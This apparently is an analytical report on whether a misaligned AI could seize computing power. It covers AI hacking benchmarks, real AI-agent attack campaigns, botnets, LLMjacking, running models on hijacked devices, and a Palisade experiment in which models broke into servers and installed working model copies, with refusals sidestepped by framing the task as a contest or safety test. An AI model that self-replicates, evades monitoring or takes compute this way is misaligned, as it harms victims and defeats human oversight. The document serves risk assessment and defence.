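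But Peter Haigh of the NCSC points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

| Test, 2026 | Model | Successes | Cost or limit | Defences |
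|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 flaws, six tries each | 300 turns per try | V8 sandbox |
| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 flaws | two hours per flaw | standard protections off |
| Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 | 3 million tokens (word fragments) per try | JavaScript engine only |
| Windows patches | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | $15,700 in total | Windows' own protections |
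| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens per run | none |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens per run | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 runs | 100 million tokens per run | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429, 42.6 hours (medians) | automated only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | $168, 15.4 hours (medians) | automated only |

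These comparisons support the second premise. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but by November its successors solved it on every attempt. A network that keeps out the best current model may therefore offer little protection against the next one. The tests can't show how much further a superhuman attacker would get, because AISI has no unsolved ranges left.

### How far open-weight models trail

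The Mythos and Astra models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can watch for misuse and cut users off. Nobody can do either once an open-weight model is public, and users can strip out its safeguards.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, the best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older. On the ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence, it matched a closed model almost seven months older.

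Open-weight models are also cheaper. A full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. Haigh also expects this during 2027. AISI is more cautious and says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that began with Mythos Preview. The lag gives defenders a few months to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find, but it offers no protection against a misaligned AI that is itself the most advanced model.

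### From a criminal zero-day to exploit_agent

Criminals were using AI agents before any model could finish AISI's ranges. In 2025 one attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for nearly every stage of a campaign to extort at least 17 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI coding assistant helped attacker breach, extort 17 distinct organizations* (2025). Anthropic also disrupted an espionage campaign in which agents did 80% to 90% of the work, according to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*.

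Users do not need to be skilled. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a beginner who got past the models' refusals by claiming he was running an authorised security test. One of the machines he reached held a bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with the keys was encrypted, and there is no evidence that he made any money.

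In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes a script that got around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. The check relied on the programmer's mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Traditional automated testing tends to miss such mistakes because they cause no crash, but a language model can detect that the code contradicts its purpose.

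The evidence that AI wrote the script is circumstantial but fairly strong. The script contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. A criminal group had planned to use it in a mass attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that finding the exploit early "may have prevented" the attack, a weaker claim than The Next Web's headline, which says Google stopped it.

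Six months later Google reported an attack program that could go from a software patch to an attack without a human. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found the program, called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The program compared popular web applications before and after a patch to find what had changed, then wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to Rediff, the program's AI models were hosted locally. If so, no AI company could have cut off access to them.

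Exploit_agent did with real websites roughly what Mythos Preview did with patches in the laboratory, but web applications are generally much easier to attack than Firefox or Windows. AI-written exploits also often fail. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online for them.

### ARTEX, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI

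By autumn 2026, attackers could download ready-made frameworks that run teams of AI agents. The best known are ARTEX, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI began as tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays or permits someone to attack it so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. CAIRN was not designed for hacking, according to its author. In ARTEX, a main agent assigns work to other agents that plan and carry out the attack, and the agents keep a shared record of their findings.

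NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report, describes one user of CAIRN. From 25 September, this hacker directed agents to break into online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, came across the exposed system and watched. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that running the models cost about $5,000, or $50 for each success.

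The attack cost about $4 for every site the agents tried, and they broke into roughly one in 12. If both rates held across a million similar sites, an attacker would spend about $4 million and get into some 80,000 of them. The success rate might well fall, because a campaign of that size would be easy to notice. Breaking into a website also doesn't mean taking over the company behind it. The appliance maker SharkNinja, another victim, said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took overall, but the security firm Gambit documented a similar campaign by other criminals against 25 companies that yielded at least 600,000 credit card records.

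*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a spy group linked to the Chinese state used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and US defence companies. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine of them. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

CyberStrikeAI has fewer recorded victims, but the intrusions went deeper. In attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, attackers took three to four days to get from one compromised machine to the accounts that control the whole network. At an internet provider, attackers using CyberStrikeAI planted hidden access points on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Microsoft investigated but could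 not tell how much of that the AI had done.

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that criminals had used the ARTEX framework since at least August against banks, government bodies, energy firms and others. Three days later, it added in a public statement that people with minimal technical expertise could now attack many targets at once. ARTEX's developer had withdrawn the code on 8 October, but this had little effect. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control pages on the open internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Many of the pages belong to security researchers and some appear twice, so the total is not a count of attackers.

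Humans started all of these campaigns, but how much they helped varied widely. The CAIRN user wrote a few lines and left the agents to work on their own. The spies using ARTEX stepped in at decision points, and in one case supplied old stolen keys that still worked. The attackers in the schools campaign broke in by hand before they started the agent. Even the test agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on hacking tasks that people had set. The campaigns are therefore evidence of what a misaligned AI could do, but not of whether one would choose to attack.

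### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but found little new in how they worked. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the AI agents mostly look for leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that, according to the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, AI lets attackers find and use long-tolerated weaknesses at far greater speed and scale, but has not created new ways to attack.

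The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five confirmed AI-assisted attacks in Switzerland succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure. A Swiss government agency says AI agents often scan for known but unpatched flaws. Italy's cybersecurity response team saw AI agents break into many systems within a few hours.

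There are exceptions. When the CAIRN agents failed to get in through a large company's main application, Fagerland saw them search for related systems, find a forgotten control panel and spend hours working out a subtle flaw in it. AISI saw the Astra models do original security research on the Zero Energy range, something it had not seen on earlier ranges.

Recorded attacks fall short of laboratory results, probably because many attackers use cheaper models than the ones AISI tests and rarely need anything more sophisticated. Easy targets are so common that an agent can move on when a system is well maintained. Recorded attacks are therefore good evidence that AI speeds up the exploitation of neglected systems, but the evidence about well-maintained ones comes almost entirely from tests.

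### Going unnoticed

No published AISI range has had a security team, human or AI, trying to catch the model. Haigh says the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He expects such attacks to be detectable, although that helps only if defenders react in time. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

The agents in recorded attacks have mostly been noisy. Google's analysts say the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", since they leave traces in code and network traffic. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* mentions telltale bursts of activity, and researchers who studied ARTEX noticed sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. A more careful program could easily avoid that mistake. Italy's response team warns that each of an agent's actions can look like normal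 traffic on its own, so defenders have to spot the overall pattern.

The record of AI attacks, like Google's count of exploited flaws, omits anything that went unnoticed. Fagerland could watch the CAIRN campaign, and Google could study exploit_agent, only because the operators had left their own systems open to the internet.

A fast enough attacker may not need much stealth. At the internet provider, the intruders were reading subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. A security team that noticed them an hour after that command would have been too late to protect those records, though it might have stopped them from keeping control of the servers.

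## Botnets: how millions of devices are taken over and lost again

Criminals were hijacking millions of computers long before AI agents could break into any. Botnets are therefore the best evidence of how hard mass hijacking is and how long hijackers keep control of the machines. They are mainly relevant to the third and fourth premises, that hijacked machines are useful to an AI and that it could profit from them before anyone responded.

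### From infection to rental

A botnet's operator needs a way in that works on many devices, such as a factory-set password that owners never changed or an old flaw that they never patched. The operator's program tries the same method on every device it can reach. Some operators instead tamper with an app, or with the device itself before anyone buys it.

Once inside, the program contacts a command server, usually by looking up a web address written into its code, and waits for orders. Devices in Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, also check the server's digital signature before carrying out its orders, according to *Kimwolf Exposed* (2025) by the Chinese security company XLab. XLab took over one of the botnet's web addresses and could count the devices that connected, but it could not have given them orders without the operators' secret key.

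Operators can use the devices or rent them to others. One use is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of devices send a website more traffic than it can handle. Another is a residential proxy service, which relays customers' traffic through people's homes so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* mentions a seller of Kimwolf proxies that advertised more than six million home IP addresses at 30 cents per gigabyte.

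To take down a botnet, police and security companies usually seize its web addresses or disconnect its command servers. Every device that relied on them then stops receiving orders. But the devices are as easy to infect as before, so the operators can often set up new servers and take over the devices again.

### Conficker, Mirai and 911 S5

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. In January 2009 the security company F-Secure estimated that it had infected about nine million computers. The program generated a new list of addresses to check for commands every day. A coalition of companies and researchers predicted the lists and registered or blocked the addresses before the operators could use them. The operators used Conficker for little beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software, and no court is known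 to have convicted its creators.

Mirai took over devices by trying factory-set logins, so it did not need a software flaw. Three young Americans, one of them a student at Rutgers University, wrote it in 2016. It tried about 60 logins on cameras, video recorders and routers, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. The three published the code that autumn. In October somebody used it to attack Dyn, a company that many websites relied on to direct visitors to their sites, and Twitter and Netflix became unreachable for hours. The three pleaded guilty in 2017, but the code stayed in use. According to The Hacker News, the four botnets that US authorities disrupted in 2026 were all variants of Mirai.

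911 S5 was a proxy business that ran from 2014 to 2022. It hid its software in free apps that promised private browsing, then sold access to the users' home connections. The US Justice Department, which led an international operation against it in 2024, linked it to more than 19 million internet addresses and said the alleged administrator had received about $99 million, which works out to only about $5 per address. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) reports that two people who track proxy services regard IPIDEA, by then the largest such service in the world, as a later version of 911 S5.

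### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru has been active since August 2024, according to *Kimwolf v7*, a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It first took over routers, cameras and similar devices. About a year later, its operators moved on to Android TV boxes with a separate program, Kimwolf.

These boxes cost $40 to $400, and sellers often advertise them as a way to watch subscription television for free. Many leave the factory with a testing feature switched on that gives anyone on the same home network full control without a password. A home router normally keeps strangers off that network, but Kimwolf's operators got past the routers through residential proxy services.

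Such a service should let customers use a household's connection only to reach the wider internet, but some of the largest did not properly stop customers from reaching other devices in the home. Krebs on Security gives the example of a guest who joins a household's Wi-Fi with a phone that has an app containing hidden proxy software. Attackers come in through the phone, and by the time the guest leaves, the host's TV box and digital photo frame are part of the botnet.

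Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old student and founder of the security company Synthient, worked out much of this. He traced the new infections to the proxy company IPIDEA, which advertised more than 100 million home connections. After one takedown, he saw Kimwolf grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. In December 2025 he warned 11 proxy companies, and IPIDEA appears to have fixed the flaw. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that dozens of providers made similar fixes, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces.

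Before that, in November 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf had set a record for DDoS attacks with one that reached 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second and lasted 35 seconds. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* puts it at nearly six times the largest attack of 2024. If two million devices took part, each sent an average of about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Cloudflare, which protects websites against such attacks, detected and blocked the attack automatically.

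The main police operation came on 19 March 2026. US agents seized web addresses and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two related botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Police in Canada and Germany moved against the suspected operators at the same time. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices in total. Their operators sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded payment from their victims.

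In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. Krebs on Security, which had named him in February, reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he did little to separate his real identity from his criminal one. He has said someone took over an old account of his and was impersonating him. The Hacker News reports that the other prime suspect is a 15-year-old living in Germany.

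### What followed the March seizures

Qrator Labs, another company that defends websites against DDoS attacks, had tracked one large botnet since March 2025. It blocked 1.33 million internet addresses in the botnet's first attack and 13.5 million in a wave of attacks in early 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026). The next quarter, the largest botnet it saw had shrunk to 2.09 million devices. Its *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) suggests the March operation as one possible reason. Qrator Labs expects the largest botnets to grow again because the number of vulnerable devices is still rising.

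The 13.5 million is a count of addresses, and the number of devices was probably lower. Home connections change address, so one TV box can appear several times. XLab saw 2.7 million Kimwolf addresses over three days, but at most 1.83 million on any one day. Counts can also be too low, because people switch their boxes off and XLab could watch only some of the command servers. XLab concluded that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million devices.

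| Botnet | Date | Reported size | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | January 2009 | about 9 million | computers (estimate) |
| Mirai | late 2016 | about 600,000 | devices at the peak |
| 911 S5 | 2014–2022 | over 19 million | addresses over several years |
| Kimwolf | December 2025 | 1.83 million | addresses active on one day |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | over 3 million | devices |
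| Largest seen by Qrator | early 2026 | 13.5 million | addresses blocked in a wave of attacks |

The number of very large attacks rose just after the seizures, then fell. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Some of the second-quarter rise may have come from attackers who bounced traffic off other people's servers to magnify it, which takes fewer hijacked devices. Cloudflare thinks the March operation may have contributed to the later fall, but the surge in between makes that hard to judge. New botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot have also appeared.

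In July 2026 Arelion, which runs one of the internet's main long-distance networks, announced that Aisuru accounted for about 33% of the DDoS traffic on its network (Arelion, 2026). Some or all of that traffic may date from before the takedown, because the announcement does not give the months it measured and much of what it describes happened in 2025. The figure therefore does not establish that Aisuru survived almost intact.

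### Commands on a blockchain

Before the seizures, unknown parties had already disabled the Kimwolf botnet's web addresses at least three times. In December 2025 its operators changed the program to look up its command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain, so that it no longer needed ordinary web addresses. In a message taunting whoever had disabled the addresses, the operators claimed to have hundreds of servers.

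A company called a registrar manages an ordinary web address for its owner. Investigators can get a court order forcing it to hand over the address, which may cut off the whole botnet. A blockchain is a ledger copied across thousands of computers. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that no company controls the ledger, so investigators have nobody to serve with an order. If they disconnect the command server, the operator writes the location of a new one into the ledger, and the devices find it the next time they look. The version that Unit 42 studied can read the ledger through five public services. If that fails, it uses a backup server hidden by the Tor anonymity network.

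Unit 42 found this version on 3 February 2026, before the seizures, so it is not evidence that Kimwolf recovered from them. Kimwolf could still be disrupted despite its blockchain directory, because its devices took their orders from servers that somebody could find and disconnect. Qrator Labs describes a newer system, Aeternum, that puts the commands themselves on another blockchain, Polygon, which leaves police no server to seize.

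Defenders would still have some options. Anyone can read a public ledger, so researchers can see when an operator changes an entry. The devices usually reach the ledger through a few public services, which could refuse suspicious requests. Police who arrest an operator might also find the secret key that controls the entry. These measures are slower and less certain than taking over a web address.

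Before blockchains, operators had other ways to avoid using a central server. In the Sality botnet, infected machines passed orders to one another. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, credits that design with protecting the botnet for an exceptionally long time. The security company CrowdStrike and police disrupted it in September 2026, when it had more than 15,000 machines, according to TechRadar.

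### How much skill it took

If the accusations are right, a few people in their teens and early twenties controlled about two million devices. Getting in through proxy services was a new idea that took some ingenuity, but XLab describes Kimwolf's functions as "not complex". The operators of JackSkid and Mossad soon copied the method, which suggests that once someone has found a new way in, people with less skill can use it.

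AI may already be helping attackers build botnets. In ITPro's *Cyber experts have been warning about AI-powered DDoS attacks* (2025), Qrator's chief technology officer says AI lets attackers find and capture vulnerable devices much faster. He credits AI with the growth of the largest botnet Qrator had seen, from about 227,000 devices in 2024 to 5.76 million in 2025. The growth alone does not prove that AI was responsible, since the Kimwolf botnet gained two million devices through a single weakness in proxy services.

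The botnets are poor evidence about well-protected machines. A TV box that lets anyone take control without a password is among the weakest devices on the internet, and it has little computing power. Criminals already compete for such boxes, so a superhuman attacker would gain little from being better at taking them. Like hijacked routers, the boxes would be more useful for hiding the attacker or reaching other devices on the same network than for computing.

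Some of those networks belong to large organisations. *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise*, by the security company Infoblox, reports that systems at about 5% of the company's customers looked up a Kimwolf-related address between early September and early October 2025, and that the number later grew substantially. A lookup may mean that somebody was probing the network from inside, but it does not show that they took control of anything.

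### Botnets that stay quiet

Kimwolf was easy to notice. Its devices checked for commands so often that its command address overtook Google at the top of Cloudflare's ranking of popular web addresses. Over three days in November 2025, its operators ordered attacks on so many targets that XLab thought they might just be showing off. An AI that wanted to keep its machines would have good reason to avoid both such frequent check-ins and such conspicuous attacks.

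Botnets that mostly relay traffic are harder to spot. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, was responsible for the malicious software. The company had evaded Google's security tests by loading the software only when an owner first switched the box on. The same software turned up in karaoke machines and healthcare devices. Krebs reports that Brundage called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative", and that the takedown probably cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised devices.

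Four months earlier, the FBI and Google had taken down NetNut, a proxy network linked to another botnet, Popa (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). NetNut belonged to a publicly traded company and sold its proxies openly, which gave investigators somewhere to start. An operator that used its devices only for itself would leave fewer clues. Most of the large botnets on record eventually lost their command servers, but this probably overstates how likely a careful operator would be to lose its machines, because botnets that nobody has found aren't on record.

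## Whether an AI could run on stolen machines

Whether the third premise holds for compute depends mostly on how much memory each machine has and how quickly the machines can pass data to one another. The number of machines is a poor guide to whether an AI could run on them, even for a botnet of two million devices.

Some projects get a lot of computing power from scattered machines. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs) at its peak. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, and large AI models usually run on them. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against using Folding@home's raw speed to estimate how much AI work such a network could do, because training and running AI models is very different from simulating proteins. Folding@home could give each computer a job to finish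 by itself, but a large AI model is harder to divide up because each step of its calculation needs the result of the step before.

### Memory and delay

A language model writes one word fragment at a time. For each fragment, data passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer uses its own part of the weights. Fetching the weights over the internet for every fragment would be far too slow, so they have to sit in memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is

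M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters, or individual weights, and b is the number of bits that each parameter takes up.

Take a model with 122 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Its weights take up 61 GB. Suppose an attacker controls TV boxes and routers with 1 GB of free memory each. One copy of the model then needs 61 devices, each holding a slice of the layers. Every device does its share of the calculation and hands the result to the next one over the internet. If each hand-off takes 50 milliseconds, a single word fragment takes

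61 × 0.05 s ≈ 3 s

and an answer of 1,000 fragments, or roughly 750 words, takes about 51 minutes. This leaves out the calculation itself, which could add a lot on a cheap TV box.

While one device in the chain works on one request, the other 60 can work on others, so the chain as a whole might produce about 20 fragments per second. But each request still advances by only one fragment every three seconds, because the model cannot start a fragment until it has the previous one. A chain like this could write many short messages in parallel, but it would be bad at tasks that need one long train of thought, such as working out how to get through a company's network before somebody notices.

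Household devices are also unreliable. If each one is switched on and reachable 99% of the time, all 61 are available at once only 54% of the time. Spare devices holding the same slices of the model would help, but each copy of the model would then need more machines.

A single data-centre GPU is much faster than the chain. Nvidia's A100 has 80 GB of memory, so the whole 61 GB model fits on it with 19 GB to spare. It reads its memory at about 2,000 GB per second. Even if it had to read the whole model for every fragment, it would need only about 0.03 seconds each time, a hundredth of the time the chain takes. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour.

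| Model size | Memory at 4 bits | Devices with 1 GB free | Delay per word fragment | 80 GB GPUs needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | 14 | 0.7 s | 1 |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 61 | 3 s | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 500 | 25 s | 7 |

Household devices would run one very large model poorly, which supports the long-standing objection from sceptics of AI takeover that scattered machines make a poor computer. The objection is weaker against an AI that puts a whole copy of itself on each machine that can hold one, because the copies only need to exchange messages, as people in an organisation do. Even the slow chains of devices might be of some use in large numbers. A botnet as large as Kimwolf could in theory hold about 30,000 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model, if its TV boxes really had that much free memory.

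The objection also gets weaker as models shrink. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may tune models to do well on such tests, so the real gain in ability could be smaller. But a model with 27 billion parameters already fits on a good gaming computer at 4 bits per parameter, and there are many more such computers than GPU servers.

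A superhuman AI attacker would probably be one of the largest models. It would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, and Air and colleagues note that it might then need specialised hardware to run them. They suggest it could get around this by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by using a different model in its place. Either would be easier to run but less capable.

### Stolen access to other people's models

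The world has plenty of suitable hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, a newer Nvidia GPU that also comes with 80 GB of memory. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2% of the total. An attacker who controlled 1% of the stock would have the equivalent of 157,000 H100s, enough to run about that many copies of the 122-billion-parameter model.

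Cloud companies rent out much of this hardware, and an intruder can reach it by breaking into a customer's account. Criminals have done this for years to mine cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking. Mining means making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Each machine can guess by itself, so weak and scattered machines are useful together for mining in a way that they aren't for running a large AI model. Business Standard (2026) reports that CrowdStrike recorded a 171% rise in crime aimed at cloud systems, including cryptojacking and the misuse of AI models.

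In LLMjacking, a thief uses a victim's paid access to large language models. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, describes it as "the new cryptomining". According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, the term dates from May 2024, and Google saw only a few cases at the start of 2026 but had found an organised trade by November.

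The losses can mount quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, a Google report published on 2 November 2026 describes LLMjacking cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations lost $1 million in total before they cut off the thieves. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is a little under $2 per call. CrowdStrike studied a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

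Small customers can lose a lot too. In February 2026 a Reddit user reported $82,314 in charges over two days from a stolen key, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. The Hacker News (2026) could not say whether this was connected to a weakness in Google's keys that researchers had just found.

Most of these thefts start with a stolen login or an access key that somebody left in public code. The thieves check that a key works by sending requests too small to trigger an alert. In several cases that Google's investigators handled, the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had not been using. More secure software would therefore not prevent most LLMjacking, although one attacker used a flaw in a program that routes requests to AI models.

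The thieves often resell the access. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. It has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud to get around usage limits, and checked the victim's bill to see how much damage this was doing.

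LLMjacking lets a thief use a model but not control the machine it runs on. A misaligned AI could get help from other models this way, but it usually could not run itself. If its developer sells access to the same model, however, a stolen account would let the AI start more copies of itself without taking its weights. Those copies would run on the developer's servers, where the developer could watch them and switch them off, and they might not cooperate with the original.

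### Models on hijacked cloud servers

To avoid its developer's monitoring, an AI would have to run on hardware that the developer does not control. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This would have kept the group's instructions hidden from commercial AI companies and left the victims to pay for the computing.

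The group has mostly targeted medical, academic and military research organisations. Ticong (2026) points out in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that such places already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI model may be easy to overlook. Some of the group's earlier break-ins went undetected for more than a year. Google has not published how long the AI models ran or how much hardware they used, so it isn't clear that a large AI workload could stay hidden for as long as a stolen password can.

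In April 2026 another attacker got into a company's Google Cloud account with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake, then installed software for running AI agents, according to Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* adds that the attacker created an extra account as a way back in, requested a larger allowance of Nvidia GPUs and ran several large servers at the company's expense.

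This is close to what a misaligned AI would have to do. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, $1 million would pay for 1,000 A100s for three to six weeks. An AI that ran up a bill as large as the worst ones Google reported could therefore run about 1,000 copies of a mid-sized model for that long. In practice it would probably get less, because cloud companies limit how many GPUs each customer can start, and a thief has to request more, as the attacker in April did. Channel Insider notes that firms that manage cloud accounts for others may notice unusual requests and costs before the customer does.

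Stolen cloud servers therefore involve a trade-off between speed and secrecy. An AI that starts 1,000 GPUs in one account gains a lot of computing power, but the account's owner is likely to notice the bill. Taking two or three GPUs from each of several hundred companies would be much harder to notice, but the AI would have to break into every one of them. Human thieves have little reason to be patient, because they can sell the access immediately and the victim pays whether or not they are caught. An AI might well be more careful, so the speed at which thieves lose most stolen accounts is only weak evidence of how long an AI could keep using one.

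Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised hardware, most of it in data centres owned by a limited number of companies. This concentration also helps defenders, because those companies can cut off an AI that depends on them. They could not do so if the AI ran on a network of independent machines with no central control, and Kryś and colleagues say nobody has a clear solution for that case.

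### Copying a model onto prepared servers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, counted a run of their self-replication experiment as a success only if the new copy on the hijacked server answered questions. The closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

| Attacking model | Model it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
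|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |

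The success rates usually quoted exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Some models refused frequently, but the researchers could often prevent this by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test. Excluding these runs makes sense for judging what a misaligned AI could do, since it would have no reason to refuse.

Breaking in was easier than installing a copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs where it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only nine. Claude Opus 4 gained full control every time but almost never installed a copy. The researchers attribute most installation failures to transfers that took too long and to agents that ran out of working memory for their notes. Newer models improved most at the installation stage.

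The chain of three servers used Qwen3.6-27B and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In separate laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each server had a different flaw, and the researchers found that the copies kept most of their ability to attack.

Moving a model takes time because the files are large. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 GB in this experiment. A link of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary for a server, can transfer them in about 16 minutes. A typical home connection, which Epoch AI says uploads at about 60 megabits per second, would need more than four hours. In some runs the agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. This works only for open-weight models.

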